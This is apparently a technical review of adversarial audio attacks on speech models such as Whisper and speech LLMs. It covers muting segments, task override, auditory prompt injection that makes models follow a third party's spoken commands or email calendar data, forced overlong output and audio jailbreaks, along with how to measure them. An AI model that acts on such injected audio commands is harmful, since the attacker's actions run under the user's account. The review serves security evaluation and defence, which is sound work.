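# Adversarial attacks on multi-task speech models beyond transcription error

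## How a speech model is told which task to perform

A speech model turns recorded speech into text, and some newer models also produce speech or commands to other software. For a long time each model did one job, so one model transcribed speech and a separate one translated the transcript. Multi-task speech models do several such jobs with one set of weights, so whoever deploys one has to tell it which job to do. OpenAI's Whisper takes this instruction as a special token, a symbol in the model's vocabulary that stands for no written word. Speech LLMs, which are large language models joined to an audio encoder, usually take it as an ordinary sentence.

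Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has computed to make a model behave as the attacker wants. It can only change the transcript of a single-task recogniser, but it can also change which task a multi-task model performs, even when the attacker can alter only the recording and not the setting that selects the task. How this works depends on where that setting enters the model.

### Whisper: the task as a token

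Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours cover 96 languages other than English. The model learned to translate from another 125,000 hours, which pair speech in other languages with English text. Whisper has an encoder for the sound and a decoder for the text. Both are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

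The encoder works on 30 seconds of audio at a time. A preprocessing step turns the waveform, 16,000 numbers per second, into a spectrogram, which records the energy of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then converts the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, 50 for each second of audio. It receives no information about the task, so the same recording yields the same vectors whether the operator wants a transcript or a translation.

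The decoder writes the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before it writes anything it receives a short row of special tokens: a start token, one of 99 language tokens, a task token for either transcription or translation, and, if the operator wants plain text, a token that switches timestamps off. From there every step is alike. The decoder computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, using the encoder's vectors and all the tokens so far. In greedy decoding, the usual and simplest method, the software picks the most probable token, adds it to the row and runs the decoder again. Output stops when the decoder produces the end token. (Radford and colleagues call this the end-of-transcript token, while Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, call it end-of-text. It is the same thing.)

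Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, write the whole process as

P(y | x, T) = ∏ₘ P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x, T)

where x is the audio, T the task, and y the output with its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the audio, the task and the tokens before it. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts a general sequence of prompt tokens where T stands, and that is closer to what happens inside the model. The task token is one entry in a list, and the list may also hold text from the previous stretch of audio.

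Suppose a speaker says *Le train part à huit heures*. The operator runs the recording through Whisper twice and changes only the task token:

| Decoder position | Transcription | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (set beforehand) | start token | start token |
| 2 (set beforehand) | French language token | French language token |
| 3 (set beforehand) | transcribe token | translate token |
| 4 (set beforehand) | no-timestamps token | no-timestamps token |
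| Output | Le train part à huit heures. | The train leaves at eight o'clock. |
| Last | end token | end token |

The two runs differ from the first output token, which is most likely to be "Le" after the transcribe token and "The" after the translate token. Each output token becomes context for the next, so an output that begins in English tends to continue in English. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) explains that the language token also affects the output, with the French language token making French output tokens more probable than those of other languages. For translation, the language token is still French because it identifies the language of the recording. Whisper translates only into English, so it needs no token for the output language.

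On ordinary recordings, the task token almost completely determines which task the model performs. Raina and Gales ran French speech through a mid-sized Whisper model and used an automatic language detector on the output. The detector's average probability for English was 0% with the transcribe token and 100% with the translate token. But the token works by shifting probabilities inside a single network that has no separate translation program, and the encoder's vectors shift the same probabilities.

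Like Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary models use an encoder, a decoder and a task tag. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent Canary model that transcribes and translates 25 European languages.

### Speech LLMs: the task as a sentence

A speech LLM replaces Whisper's decoder with a general language model. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) divides such systems into an encoder, an adapter and a sequence model. The encoder turns sound into vectors, much as Whisper's does. The adapter reshapes these vectors to fit the language model, which normally receives one vector, called an embedding, for each token of text. The sequence model is the language model itself, which receives the adapted audio vectors and the embeddings of the written prompt as one sequence and generates text token by token.

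The encoder in Mistral AI's Voxtral derives from Whisper's and emits 50 vectors per second, according to the technical report *Voxtral* (2025). Half an hour of audio would produce 90,000 vectors, too many for the language model's context window of about 32,000 tokens, so the adapter merges every four into one. The merged vectors have the same dimensions as word embeddings, but they are not words. To find out what an adapter passes on, *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) has to look up the vocabulary token nearest to each vector and check whether the result resembles a transcript, a translation or a phonetic spelling.

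In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a model that searches for the output y that maximises P(y | Enc(x), p), where x is the audio and p is the written prompt. Whisper's formula is the same, except that it uses a task token instead of a written prompt. A written prompt allows a much wider range of tasks because the operator need not pick from a fixed list. It can ask for a transcript of the French sentence about the train, a translation into Chinese, or the speaker's gender with the reply in French.

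*Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) uses one chat format for recognition, translation and questions about a recording, with a placeholder for the audio and the task in the user's text. Voxtral uses both written requests and task tokens. Its developers kept a special token for transcription because that task is unambiguous and a written prompt would add nothing. They also used task tokens in early training, where a stretch of speech was followed by its transcript in half of the examples and by the text of what came next in the other half. Both are valid continuations of the same audio, so the model needed a token to indicate which one to produce.

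The audio can enter the language model as continuous features or discrete tokens. Continuous features are the adapter's vectors, which can take any values. To make discrete tokens, the system replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and these numbers are added to the language model's vocabulary. Either form can support many tasks. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) trained language models on both for six prompted tasks, from transcription to emotion recognition. The choice matters more to an attacker, because it determines whether an attack on the waveform or one on the tokens is feasible, as *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) notes. Choosing the nearest entry is a form of rounding, so a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the chosen entry the same, and an attacker can't use such changes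 to learn how to improve the attack. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. It tested the attack on 13 models, of which nine use continuous features, three use discrete tokens, and one uses a mixture.

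Current models do much more than transcribe and translate. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a model that accepts speech in 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects, holds spoken conversations and calls software tools. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares the model's predecessor with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on recognition, translation and dialogue, and reports that the Qwen model is better at recognition and translation, though this is the developer's own comparison. The benchmark *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) covers 30 configurations with native audio input, 16 of them proprietary. These include Gemini, Qwen-Omni, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, Xiaomi's MiMo, NVIDIA's Nemotron and the open version of Meta's Muse Spark. Attack research lags behind these models. Raina and colleagues attacked Whisper, and Ma and colleagues attacked IBM's Granite-Speech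 and Qwen2-Audio, which reuses Whisper's encoder.

### When the recording is also an instruction

Before speech LLMs, developers built voice assistants as pipelines in which a recogniser transcribed the user's speech, a text model wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. *OmniVChat* (2026) contrasts these pipelines with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which processes audio natively and responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average. Speed is one reason developers moved away from pipelines. Arora and colleagues add that errors compound from stage to stage in a pipeline and that a transcript omits tone of voice, which may be the only sign that a remark is sarcastic.

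The transcript also served as a checkpoint, because any effect the audio had on the recogniser reached the text model as written words, which an operator could log, read or filter. Pipelines were still vulnerable, since written words can also carry a malicious instruction. A speech LLM, however, generates its answer directly from the audio vectors and need not produce a transcript first.

A recording also has no fixed role in the prompt. Voxtral's developers fine-tuned it on some examples that pair audio with a written question about it, and on others in which the audio is itself the request. They first made the spoken requests with a synthetic voice. The resulting model coped poorly with real speakers, especially those with an accent, and its most common mistake was to transcribe their questions instead of answering them. A change of voice was thus enough to switch the model's task, without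 any attack. To correct this, the developers added questions cut from genuine recordings.

Suppose a user uploads a recording of a meeting and asks for a summary. Someone in the meeting says, "Send the minutes to everyone on the list." The model should treat this sentence as material to summarize, but it is phrased as a request, and the model has learned from thousands of examples to act on spoken requests. The user's real instruction may also be spoken. Chen and colleagues point out that in voice chat, one audio input can contain the instruction, the material, or both. This overlap is exploited in auditory prompt injection, in which a third party's audio makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's.

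Confusing a speech model about its task can do more harm when the model can call tools. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a speech-to-speech model with a dedicated output channel for tool calls. At every time step, the model adds up, with fixed weights, the encoded user audio, the latest token of its own reply and the latest token of the tool channel. It then predicts the next tool-channel token from the running context. The correct token is usually padding, which means no call, and the developers trained the model on this padding to prevent spurious calls. The user's audio is therefore a direct input to the prediction that starts a tool call.

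### Adversarial audio and the older aims

An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a neural network give a wrong output. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) writes it as x + δ, where x is the recording as a list of sample values and δ, the perturbation, is a list of small numbers to add to them.

Finding δ is an optimisation problem. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its weights. This lets an attacker compute a gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction a small change to each sample in the recording would affect the output. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording in small steps until the wanted output becomes the most probable one.

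Without a limit this procedure could simply drown the speaker in noise. Carlini and Wagner therefore solved

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The term ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the target transcript t, c sets the weight given to that error relative to keeping the perturbation quiet, and dBₓ(δ) is the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording. After each success, Carlini and Wagner lowered the loudness limit τ and searched again, until they found no further solution. Raina and colleagues use a simpler limit on amplitude. After each step, they cut any sample value above a fixed maximum back to that maximum. Neither limit guarantees that a listener won't notice the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner concede that their measure of distortion may be imperfect.

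Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that only transcribes. Earlier attacks on such systems aimed for any wrong transcript and were measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Carlini and Wagner thought little of this aim, since a misspelt word hardly helps an attacker, and tried instead to produce a transcript they had chosen. They assigned ten incorrect target phrases to each of 100 recordings and counted a success only when the output matched the phrase exactly. Every attempt succeeded. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking, and one example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics processor. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech,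 or output nothing when given speech.

The perfect score applies to sound files fed directly into a known model. Carlini and Wagner did not play their examples through a loudspeaker, and *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that most of them stop working when imperceptible random noise is added. Each perturbation was also computed for a single recording. The attacker needs that whole recording before starting the computation, so the attack cannot be used on live speech.

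Universal perturbations remove that last restriction. The attacker optimises one piece of audio to maximise the product of the probabilities of the wanted output across many training recordings, then tests it on recordings not used in the optimisation. Raina and colleagues trace the idea to Neekhara and colleagues in 2019, whose perturbation had to cover the entire recording, and to Li and colleagues in 2020, whose perturbation did not need to be aligned with the speech. Raina and colleagues place a short universal segment in front of the recording, where it can play before the speaker starts talking. They use it to mute Whisper, meaning to make it output nothing, and present muting as a new aim. Carlini and Wagner had already hidden speech from DeepSpeech in 2018, so the novelty is that the same segment is used for every recording.

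An attacker can make a multi-task speech model perform the wrong task, which is not possible with a single-task recogniser. The model computes P(y | x, T) from both the audio x, which the attacker controls, and the task instruction T, which the operator controls, so a suitable change to x can outweigh T. Raina and Gales call this a model-control attack. Their example is task override, in which Whisper translates even though its task token specifies transcription. The attacker doesn't need the output to contain a particular sentence, and the output may be a good translation of what the speaker said. The model must already be able to perform the substitute task. Whisper has few such tasks, but a speech LLM can do whatever its language model can do on request, including sending an email if the operator has connected the necessary tools.

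## Defining the attack and its measure of success

Before computing any adversarial audio, a tester has to decide what the attacker wants and what the attacker can access, because the same output can be a success for one attacker and a failure for another. For example, if an operator sets Whisper to transcribe French and it writes a good English translation instead, a task override has succeeded but a muting attack has failed.

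### What attackers want

The simplest goal of an attack is to make the model produce an empty transcript. This helps someone who posts hate speech on a platform that moderates by reading transcripts, and it harms the people who then hear the recording. Raina and colleagues point out that the same muting audio segment can also protect a speaker whose call is intercepted and automatically transcribed to look for private details, in which case only the eavesdropper loses. The attack gets the same test score in both cases, but the speaker can rely on that score less. Raina and colleagues think a muting segment is unlikely to work on a model other than the one they trained it on. Someone posting hate speech only has to get past one known model once, but an eavesdropper who keeps the recording can try a different model later.

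An attacker may also want to mute a model for only some speakers. Ma and colleagues computed segments intended to mute a speech LLM when the speaker is a woman, or when the language is French, without affecting other speech. Someone who wants to exclude a group from a service could use this to cut off its members' captions or voice assistants. Because the service keeps working for everyone else, an operator who watches only the overall failure rate may not notice.

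The attacker's gain is less clear when a model is made to perform another task or answer in another language. Raina and Gales do not identify anyone who would benefit from making a model translate speech instead of transcribing it. The harm is easier to see, since a court that needs a witness's own words could receive a fluent English translation instead. Ma and colleagues expect such attacks to be harder to detect than attacks that silence the model, because the model still appears to work.

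An attacker can force overlong output by lowering the probability of the end token, the reverse of muting. This benefits a vandal or a competitor, while the operator pays for the extra computing and other users wait. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) slowed recognisers such as Whisper by up to 40 times in this way. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did the same to speech LLMs that answer in speech, with a perturbation confined to the moments when someone is talking. On LFM2.5-Audio, a small conversational model, the average reply grew from 198 tokens to 942, and 87% of replies ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The wording of the replies hardly changed, and most of the extra output was silence with scattered fragments of speech. Peak memory rose only from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes, so the main harm is probably delay, as the model computes its tokens one after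 another.

An attacker may want the model to give the user text of the attacker's choosing. Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack made models deliver false claims and phishing links. It also made models state that the recording was empty. For the user, this is much the same as muting, but a tester who counts only blank outputs would not record it as a success.

An attacker who triggers a tool call makes the system act, for example by starting a download or emailing the user's calendar entries. The user suffers most because the action runs under their account, but anyone whose details are in the calendar may also be harmed.

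The last goal is to make the model answer a request it should refuse, which is usually called a jailbreak. The person asking normally benefits, and the attack harms whoever the answer is later used against, as well as the provider's reputation.

### What attackers can reach

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Chen and colleagues note that this attacker controls the whole input, including the written instruction, and has little need to hide anything because nobody else is listening. A third-party attacker controls only a recording that someone else will play to the model, such as a podcast, a voice message or one participant's audio in an online meeting. This attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, and the user may be listening, so the attack has to work under many different instructions and sound harmless. High success rates for user attacks are therefore weak evidence that third-party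 attacks will succeed.

An attacker without the model's weights can only send audio to a service and read what comes back. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see inside the deployed model, yet they compute their segments from the model's weights. This is consistent if the operator runs a model with public weights, such as Qwen2-Audio, or if the segment transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not made for. They leave attacks without the weights to future work. Cheng and colleagues did test transfer, and audio computed on one of their three models succeeded on another in only 7% to 13% of trials.

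*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model's weights nor its system prompt and plays a spoken command while the user is talking. The command may be in a foreign language, distorted until it resembles background noise, or shifted above the range of human hearing. Of the 11 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command most often, in 69% of trials on average.

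| Goal | Least access in published attacks | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Weights to compute the segment, then only the recording | The output is empty or blank |
| Silence for some speakers | As for silence | Outputs are blank for the targeted group and normal for everyone else |
| Another task or language | As for silence | The output is what the model would produce if set to the substitute task |
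| Overlong output | Weights to alter someone else's recording; for a user, a spoken request built to draw a long answer | The output reaches the length limit, and does not on clean audio |
| Chosen text | The recording alone if the command may be audible; weights to hide it | The attacker's exact text appears |
| Tool call | Sound near the user's microphone | The right tool runs with the attacker's arguments |
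| Answer the model should refuse | An ordinary user account | The model gives the harmful content, having refused the plain request |

The entry on overlong output is based on a comparison that Cheng and colleagues made for another purpose. They adapted two attacks on text models to speech and called them largely ineffective. But the attacks made LFM2.5-Audio and a second model produce output up to the length limit in 29% to 48% of trials, a rate that would worry an operator.

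### Why word error rate is not enough

Suppose a woman says the ten-word sentence *Ma sœur vend des légumes au marché tous les samedis*, and the operator has set the model to transcribe. The table compares three possible outputs under attack, with word errors counted against the French sentence and BLEU (explained below) computed against the English translation in the last row.

| Output | Words deleted | Words substituted | Word error rate | Muted | Probability of English | BLEU |
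|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 10 | 0 | 100% | yes | no text to judge | 0 |
| Purple ladder seven under carpet slowly because window green Tuesday | 0 | 10 | 100% | no | high | 0 |
| My sister sells vegetables at the market every Saturday | 1 | 9 | 100% | no | high | 100 |

The word error rate is 100% in all three cases, although the first output is silence from a muted model, the second is nonsense from a broken model, and the third is a translation from a successful task override. Splitting the errors by type identifies the silence but barely separates the nonsense from the translation. The rate can also exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, so fifty words of nonsense would score 500% against a ten-word reference.

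Word error rate is still a poor measure of the attack's success when the output is scored against an English reference. When Raina and Gales ran Whisper on French speech in its normal translation mode, without any attack, its word error rate against human translations was 55%. Most sentences have several good translations, and each departure from the reference counts as an error.

### Measures that fit the goal

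To measure silence, Raina and colleagues report the muted share, the percentage of recordings for which the model outputs the end token first. Ma and colleagues also count outputs that contain only spaces or line breaks. Both papers also report the average output length in words, which can reveal an attack that shortens transcripts without emptying them. But a few very long outputs can distort the average. In one test on IBM's Granite-Speech, 46% of outputs were empty, yet the average fell only from 17.8 words to 16.2 because the model sometimes repeated phrases when the attack failed. If an attack is meant to silence only one group, the tester needs the muted share for each group, since a segment that mutes everybody would also get a perfect score on the targeted group.

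To measure a change of language, Ma and colleagues, like Raina and Gales, use a language detector's average probability that the output is in, say, English. An average of 43% could mean that every output is a mixture or that 43% of outputs are fully English. Raina and Gales looked at the distribution and found that each recording had switched almost completely or not at all. The distribution is worth checking every time, because the average works as a success rate only when the outputs split this way.

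BLEU and COMET measure the quality of the English translation, which the detector cannot do, as the purple ladder shows. BLEU counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100 and gives low scores to correct paraphrases. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It compares the output with both the source sentence and the reference, so it can give credit for different wording. Both scores need to be compared with the model's score without an attack. On the French recordings, Whisper's BLEU was 17.4 in translation mode without an attack and 17.5 under the strongest attack, so by this measure the attack matched the model's normal translation quality. COMET was slightly lower under attack, at 47.4 compared with 51.0 without.

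Chen and colleagues use two rates to measure attacks that try to make a model output chosen text. The injection rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's exact text appears in the output, which a program can check by matching strings. The behaviour rate is the share in which the intended misbehaviour occurs. It can be lower than the injection rate, because some models repeated an injected falsehood and then corrected it, or higher, because a model may do what the attacker wants without using the exact text.

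String matching cannot show whether a reply "behaves" wrongly, so Chen and colleagues have three language models judge it and average their verdicts. Liu and colleagues use one model and warn that it may be biased, so they call it an aid rather than an oracle. A tester can check the judge by having people label a few hundred of the same outputs. This check matters most for jailbreaks, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful.

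Tool calls leave firmer evidence, and Chen and colleagues split their behaviour rate into three factors:

behaviour rate = Pᵢ × Pₛ × Pₑ

Pᵢ is the share of trials in which the model attempts a call. Pₛ is the share of those attempts with correct syntax, and Pₑ is the share of the syntactically correct calls that run with the right tool name and arguments. Their product is therefore the share of all trials in which the attack succeeds, and the separate factors show at which step it fails. When Chen and colleagues tried to make Voxtral-Mini read the calendar and email it out, they got 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59, although the injected text appeared in 89% of trials. The attack often stopped because the model asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

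Tests of attacks on tool calls should also record whether the model completed the user's own request. Liu and colleagues report this rate alongside the attack's success rate, and the two sometimes add up to more than 100%. When commands were shifted above the range of hearing, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5% of trials and completed the user's task in 51%, so it did both in at least 37.5%. In those trials, users got what they asked for and had little reason to suspect an attack. All the calls ran in a sandbox, and Liu and colleagues caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions.

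### Controls

An attack's success rate should first be compared with results on the same recordings without the attack. When Qwen2-Audio was asked to translate unmodified English speech into French, the detector rated its output 17.5% likely to be English on average. That is the baseline for an attack that tries to keep the output in English. For task override, Raina and Gales ran the unmodified recordings in both modes. The transcription results show what the attack has to change, and the translation results show the best it could achieve.

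The no-attack run also helps identify models that seem secure only because they often fail to carry out commands, whether from the user or an attacker. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed injected commands least often, in 27% of trials. But it completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Replacing the attack with a random segment of the same length and loudness tests whether the effect depends on the optimisation or whether any unexpected noise would cause it. When Raina and colleagues put a random segment in front of their recordings, Whisper behaved exactly as it did without one. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the speech, LFM2.5-Audio's replies averaged 206 tokens, close to the 198 for clean audio.

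An attack must be tested on recordings and instructions that the attacker didn't use in the optimisation. Raina and colleagues trained on part of a collection of audiobooks and tested on another part, then on TED talks, television programmes and volunteers' recordings. Ma and colleagues trained with a request for a transcript and tested with requests for a translation or the speaker's gender. Chen and colleagues used 100 user instructions for training and 100 different ones for testing. This separation matters because audio that they optimised for a single pair of instructions, without their technique for holding the model's attention, transferred poorly to new instructions.

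Decoding settings can change the result as much as the choice of model. Beam search, an alternative to greedy decoding, keeps several candidate outputs and compares their total scores. On Granite-Speech, the segment that muted 98.5% of recordings under greedy decoding muted only 46% under beam search. Most chat systems draw each token at random according to its probability, with a temperature setting that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. When Chen and colleagues raised Voxtral-Mini's temperature from the default 0.7 to 1.3, their attack weakened, most quickly for tool calls, because random choices can break their strict format. The overlong-output attack of Cheng and colleagues worked about equally well with greedy decoding and with random draws. Product tests should use the product's own settings and, if those involve chance, run each recording several times.

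### How sure a success rate is

Many results in this field rest on 100 trials per condition. Suppose an attack succeeds in 95 of them. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.95, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The midpoint of the interval is 0.933 and the margin is 0.045, so the true rate is probably between about 89% and 98%. The interval extends further below 95% than above it because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Even with 100 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be as low as about 96%.

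Such intervals make small improvements less convincing. Cheng and colleagues report 87% success for their full method on LFM2.5-Audio and 79% for a simpler one that only suppresses the end token. With 100 trials each, the intervals run from 79% to 92% and from 70% to 86%, so these results alone do not establish which method is better. The full method did better on all three of their models, which makes the advantage more believable.

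The formula also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the population the tester wants to study. Chen and colleagues ran 13,000 trials without tool calls, but these used only 130 pieces of adversarial audio, one for each combination of 13 models and ten target texts. They tested each piece with 100 instructions. The trials are therefore good evidence of how reliably a given piece works with new instructions, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker who starts again with another recording would produce a piece that works. Universal segments have the same problem, because thousands of test recordings may share one segment. A careful tester computes several segments from different random starting points and reports how much the success rate varies between them.

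### Whether a listener would notice

A third party's attack also has to go unnoticed by human listeners, and most papers estimate this with formulas. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the recording with the power of the change. At 20 decibels the change has a hundredth of the recording's power, and at 30 decibels a thousandth. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites a music industry rule that the SNR must be at least 20 decibels for noise to be imperceptible, though its own attack does not always meet it. Mel-cepstral distance (MCD) compares the shapes of the original and altered spectra on a scale modelled on human hearing, and a lower value means they are closer. PESQ predicts how listeners would rate the speech quality. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) explains that PESQ was a standard for telephone lines, runs from −0.5 to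 4.5, and replaces human raters because they are slow and expensive. STOI estimates how intelligible speech is, with 1 as the best score.

Chen and colleagues used all four to compare methods of blending an attack into its carrier, the ordinary recording that hides it. Two add a perturbation to the waveform, one capping its amplitude and the other penalizing its total energy. Their own method filters the carrier so that the changes resemble room echo.

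| Blending method | Carrier | SNR (dB) | MCD | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, amplitude capped | Speech | 9.9 | 8.4 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| | Other sounds | 12.8 | 4.2 | – | – |
| | Music | 14.7 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Added, energy penalised | Speech | 22.2 | 5.6 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| | Other sounds | 25.3 | 3.0 | – | – |
| | Music | 27.2 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Echo-like filtering | Speech | 29.3 | 4.2 | 3.16 | 0.92 |
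| | Other sounds | 28.6 | 2.4 | – | – |
| | Music | 30.1 | 2.8 | – | – |

The echo-like method scores best on every measure, but its scores are not directly comparable with the others because, for that method alone, Chen and colleagues used a reference recording that already had echo added. The 28.6 to 30.1 decibels therefore measure how far the attack departs from an echoing recording, and leave out the echo itself, which is the part a listener would be most likely to hear.

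The reason for this choice is that SNR subtracts one waveform from the other sample by sample, so even a faint, natural echo counts as a large error. A listener who never heard the original also can't compare the two. Real rooms echo, and a little reverberation on a voice message would not alarm anyone. The argument is weaker for a podcast recorded in a studio. It is also weaker when only 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording carry the attack, as in another experiment, because the room would seem to change mid-sentence. Even compared with the echoing copy, speech scored only 3.16 on PESQ, while *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* treats scores above 4.0 as high quality.

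SNR doesn't apply to a universal segment placed in front of the speech, because the segment doesn't overlap a recording. Raina and colleagues limit the segment to 0.64 seconds and a maximum amplitude of 0.02, and expect it to sound like static. Raina and Gales allow their strongest segment 5.12 seconds and a maximum amplitude of 2.0, which is effectively no amplitude limit because digital audio normally runs from −1 to 1. Their best results on task override come from this setting.

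Only tests with human listeners can establish what people hear, and *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) calls user studies the most direct measure. Chen and colleagues state that their experiments involved no human subjects, but they have put audio samples online for readers to judge. Liu and colleagues tested volunteers with a commercial phone and report that some injected commands were hard to notice or understand, but these commands were separate voices or sounds laid over the user's speech rather than changes to a carrier.

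Older listening tests are a reason to be cautious about the word "imperceptible". In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), the attack hid its perturbation beneath louder sounds that should mask it, and was designed to still work when played in a room. When asked, listeners reported hearing noise in 83% of these recordings and 6% of the clean ones. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked 25 people whether recordings were clean. They judged 36% of the examples made with masking to be clean, compared with 82% of the untouched originals. Comparing the 36% with 100% instead of 82% would overstate how noticeable the attack was.

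These studies also offer designs to copy. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) played 30 pairs of recordings to 35 people and asked whether the two differed. In nine of the pairs the recordings were identical, which exposes people who always answer yes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) asked volunteers whether they heard normal audio, noise or talking, and whether they could make out the content, which comes closer to what a victim would notice. *Dompteur* (2021) asked people to rate several versions of a recording, including an unmarked copy of the original, against the original. A test of AudioHijack in that format could include the original, the echoing copy and the attack, so that the ratings would separate the effect of the echo from that of the adversarial changes.

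## Silencing the model

A muting attack only has to control the first token of the output. If the model outputs the end token first, the transcript is empty no matter how much speech the audio contains.

### A sound for "end"

Raina and colleagues look for one universal segment a that solves

maximise ∏ⱼ P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ xⱼ, T), subject to |aᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

Here xⱼ is the j-th training recording, a ⊕ xⱼ is that recording with the segment placed in front, y₁ is the first output token, and T denotes the special tokens that set the language and task. The maximum amplitude, ε, is 0.02. Because the objective is a product, a near-zero probability for one recording brings the whole value close to zero. The segment therefore can't score well by muting only half of the recordings, even if it mutes them perfectly.

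A 0.64-second segment at 16,000 samples per second gives the attacker 10,240 numbers to adjust while the model's weights stay fixed. Raina and colleagues consider this too few for the segment to overfit the training recordings, and they found that optimising it for longer only made it stronger. Computing the segment on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, took about half an hour for the smallest Whisper model and 8.4 hours for the largest one they attacked.

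In ordinary use, the sound of the word "boy" makes the token "boy" probable. The end token represents no word, so it has no sound of its own, and Whisper has learned to produce it once the speech is fully transcribed. The optimisation finds a sound that makes the end token the most probable first output, whatever speech follows. Raina and colleagues call this sound an acoustic realisation of the token. Whisper's software also has a detector for recordings without speech, which could have produced the empty transcripts, but they ruled this out because it never reported "no speech" for an attacked recording.

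### Muting Whisper

Raina and colleagues used 2,864 clips from the LibriSpeech collection of audiobooks to compute a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, then tested each segment on 2,939 other clips. The models come in four sizes, each with an English-only and a multilingual version, and do not include Whisper's largest version, which has 1.55 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of clips muted. For the translation columns, they used the segment computed for English transcription on the multilingual model while it was set to translate speech from another language.

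| Size | Weights (millions) | English-only, transcription | Multilingual, transcription | From French | From German | From Russian | From Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| base | 74 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| small | 244 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| medium | 769 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

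On English transcription, the attack almost always works, while a random segment has no effect. The clips it failed to mute were mostly long. Their normal transcripts averaged 75 words on the multilingual tiny model, compared with 18 for the muted clips, and 43 words on the medium model, compared with 17. The attack still shortened these transcripts, to 11 and 25 words respectively, almost entirely by deleting words.

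Whisper's 30-second window may explain some of these failures. Reading 75 words aloud takes nearly half a minute, so adding the segment can push the last words into a second window, which contains no adversarial audio. This explanation is less likely for the medium model's failures, because those clips were shorter. The window also matters when applying the results to long recordings, because the average test clip lasted just over six seconds, whereas only the first window of an hour-long podcast would contain the segment.

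Raina and colleagues measured saliency to find out which part of the audio drives the first token. Saliency here is the size of the gradient of that token's probability with respect to the samples in each part. In the clips that the multilingual tiny model failed to transcribe, average saliency was 835 for the segment and 5 for the speech. In the clips where the attack failed, it was 101 for the segment and 192 for the speech. They conclude that the attack succeeds when the segment dominates the model's prediction. But the attack failed on only about a dozen clips for this model, and on three of the eight models, the segment had the higher saliency even when the attack failed.

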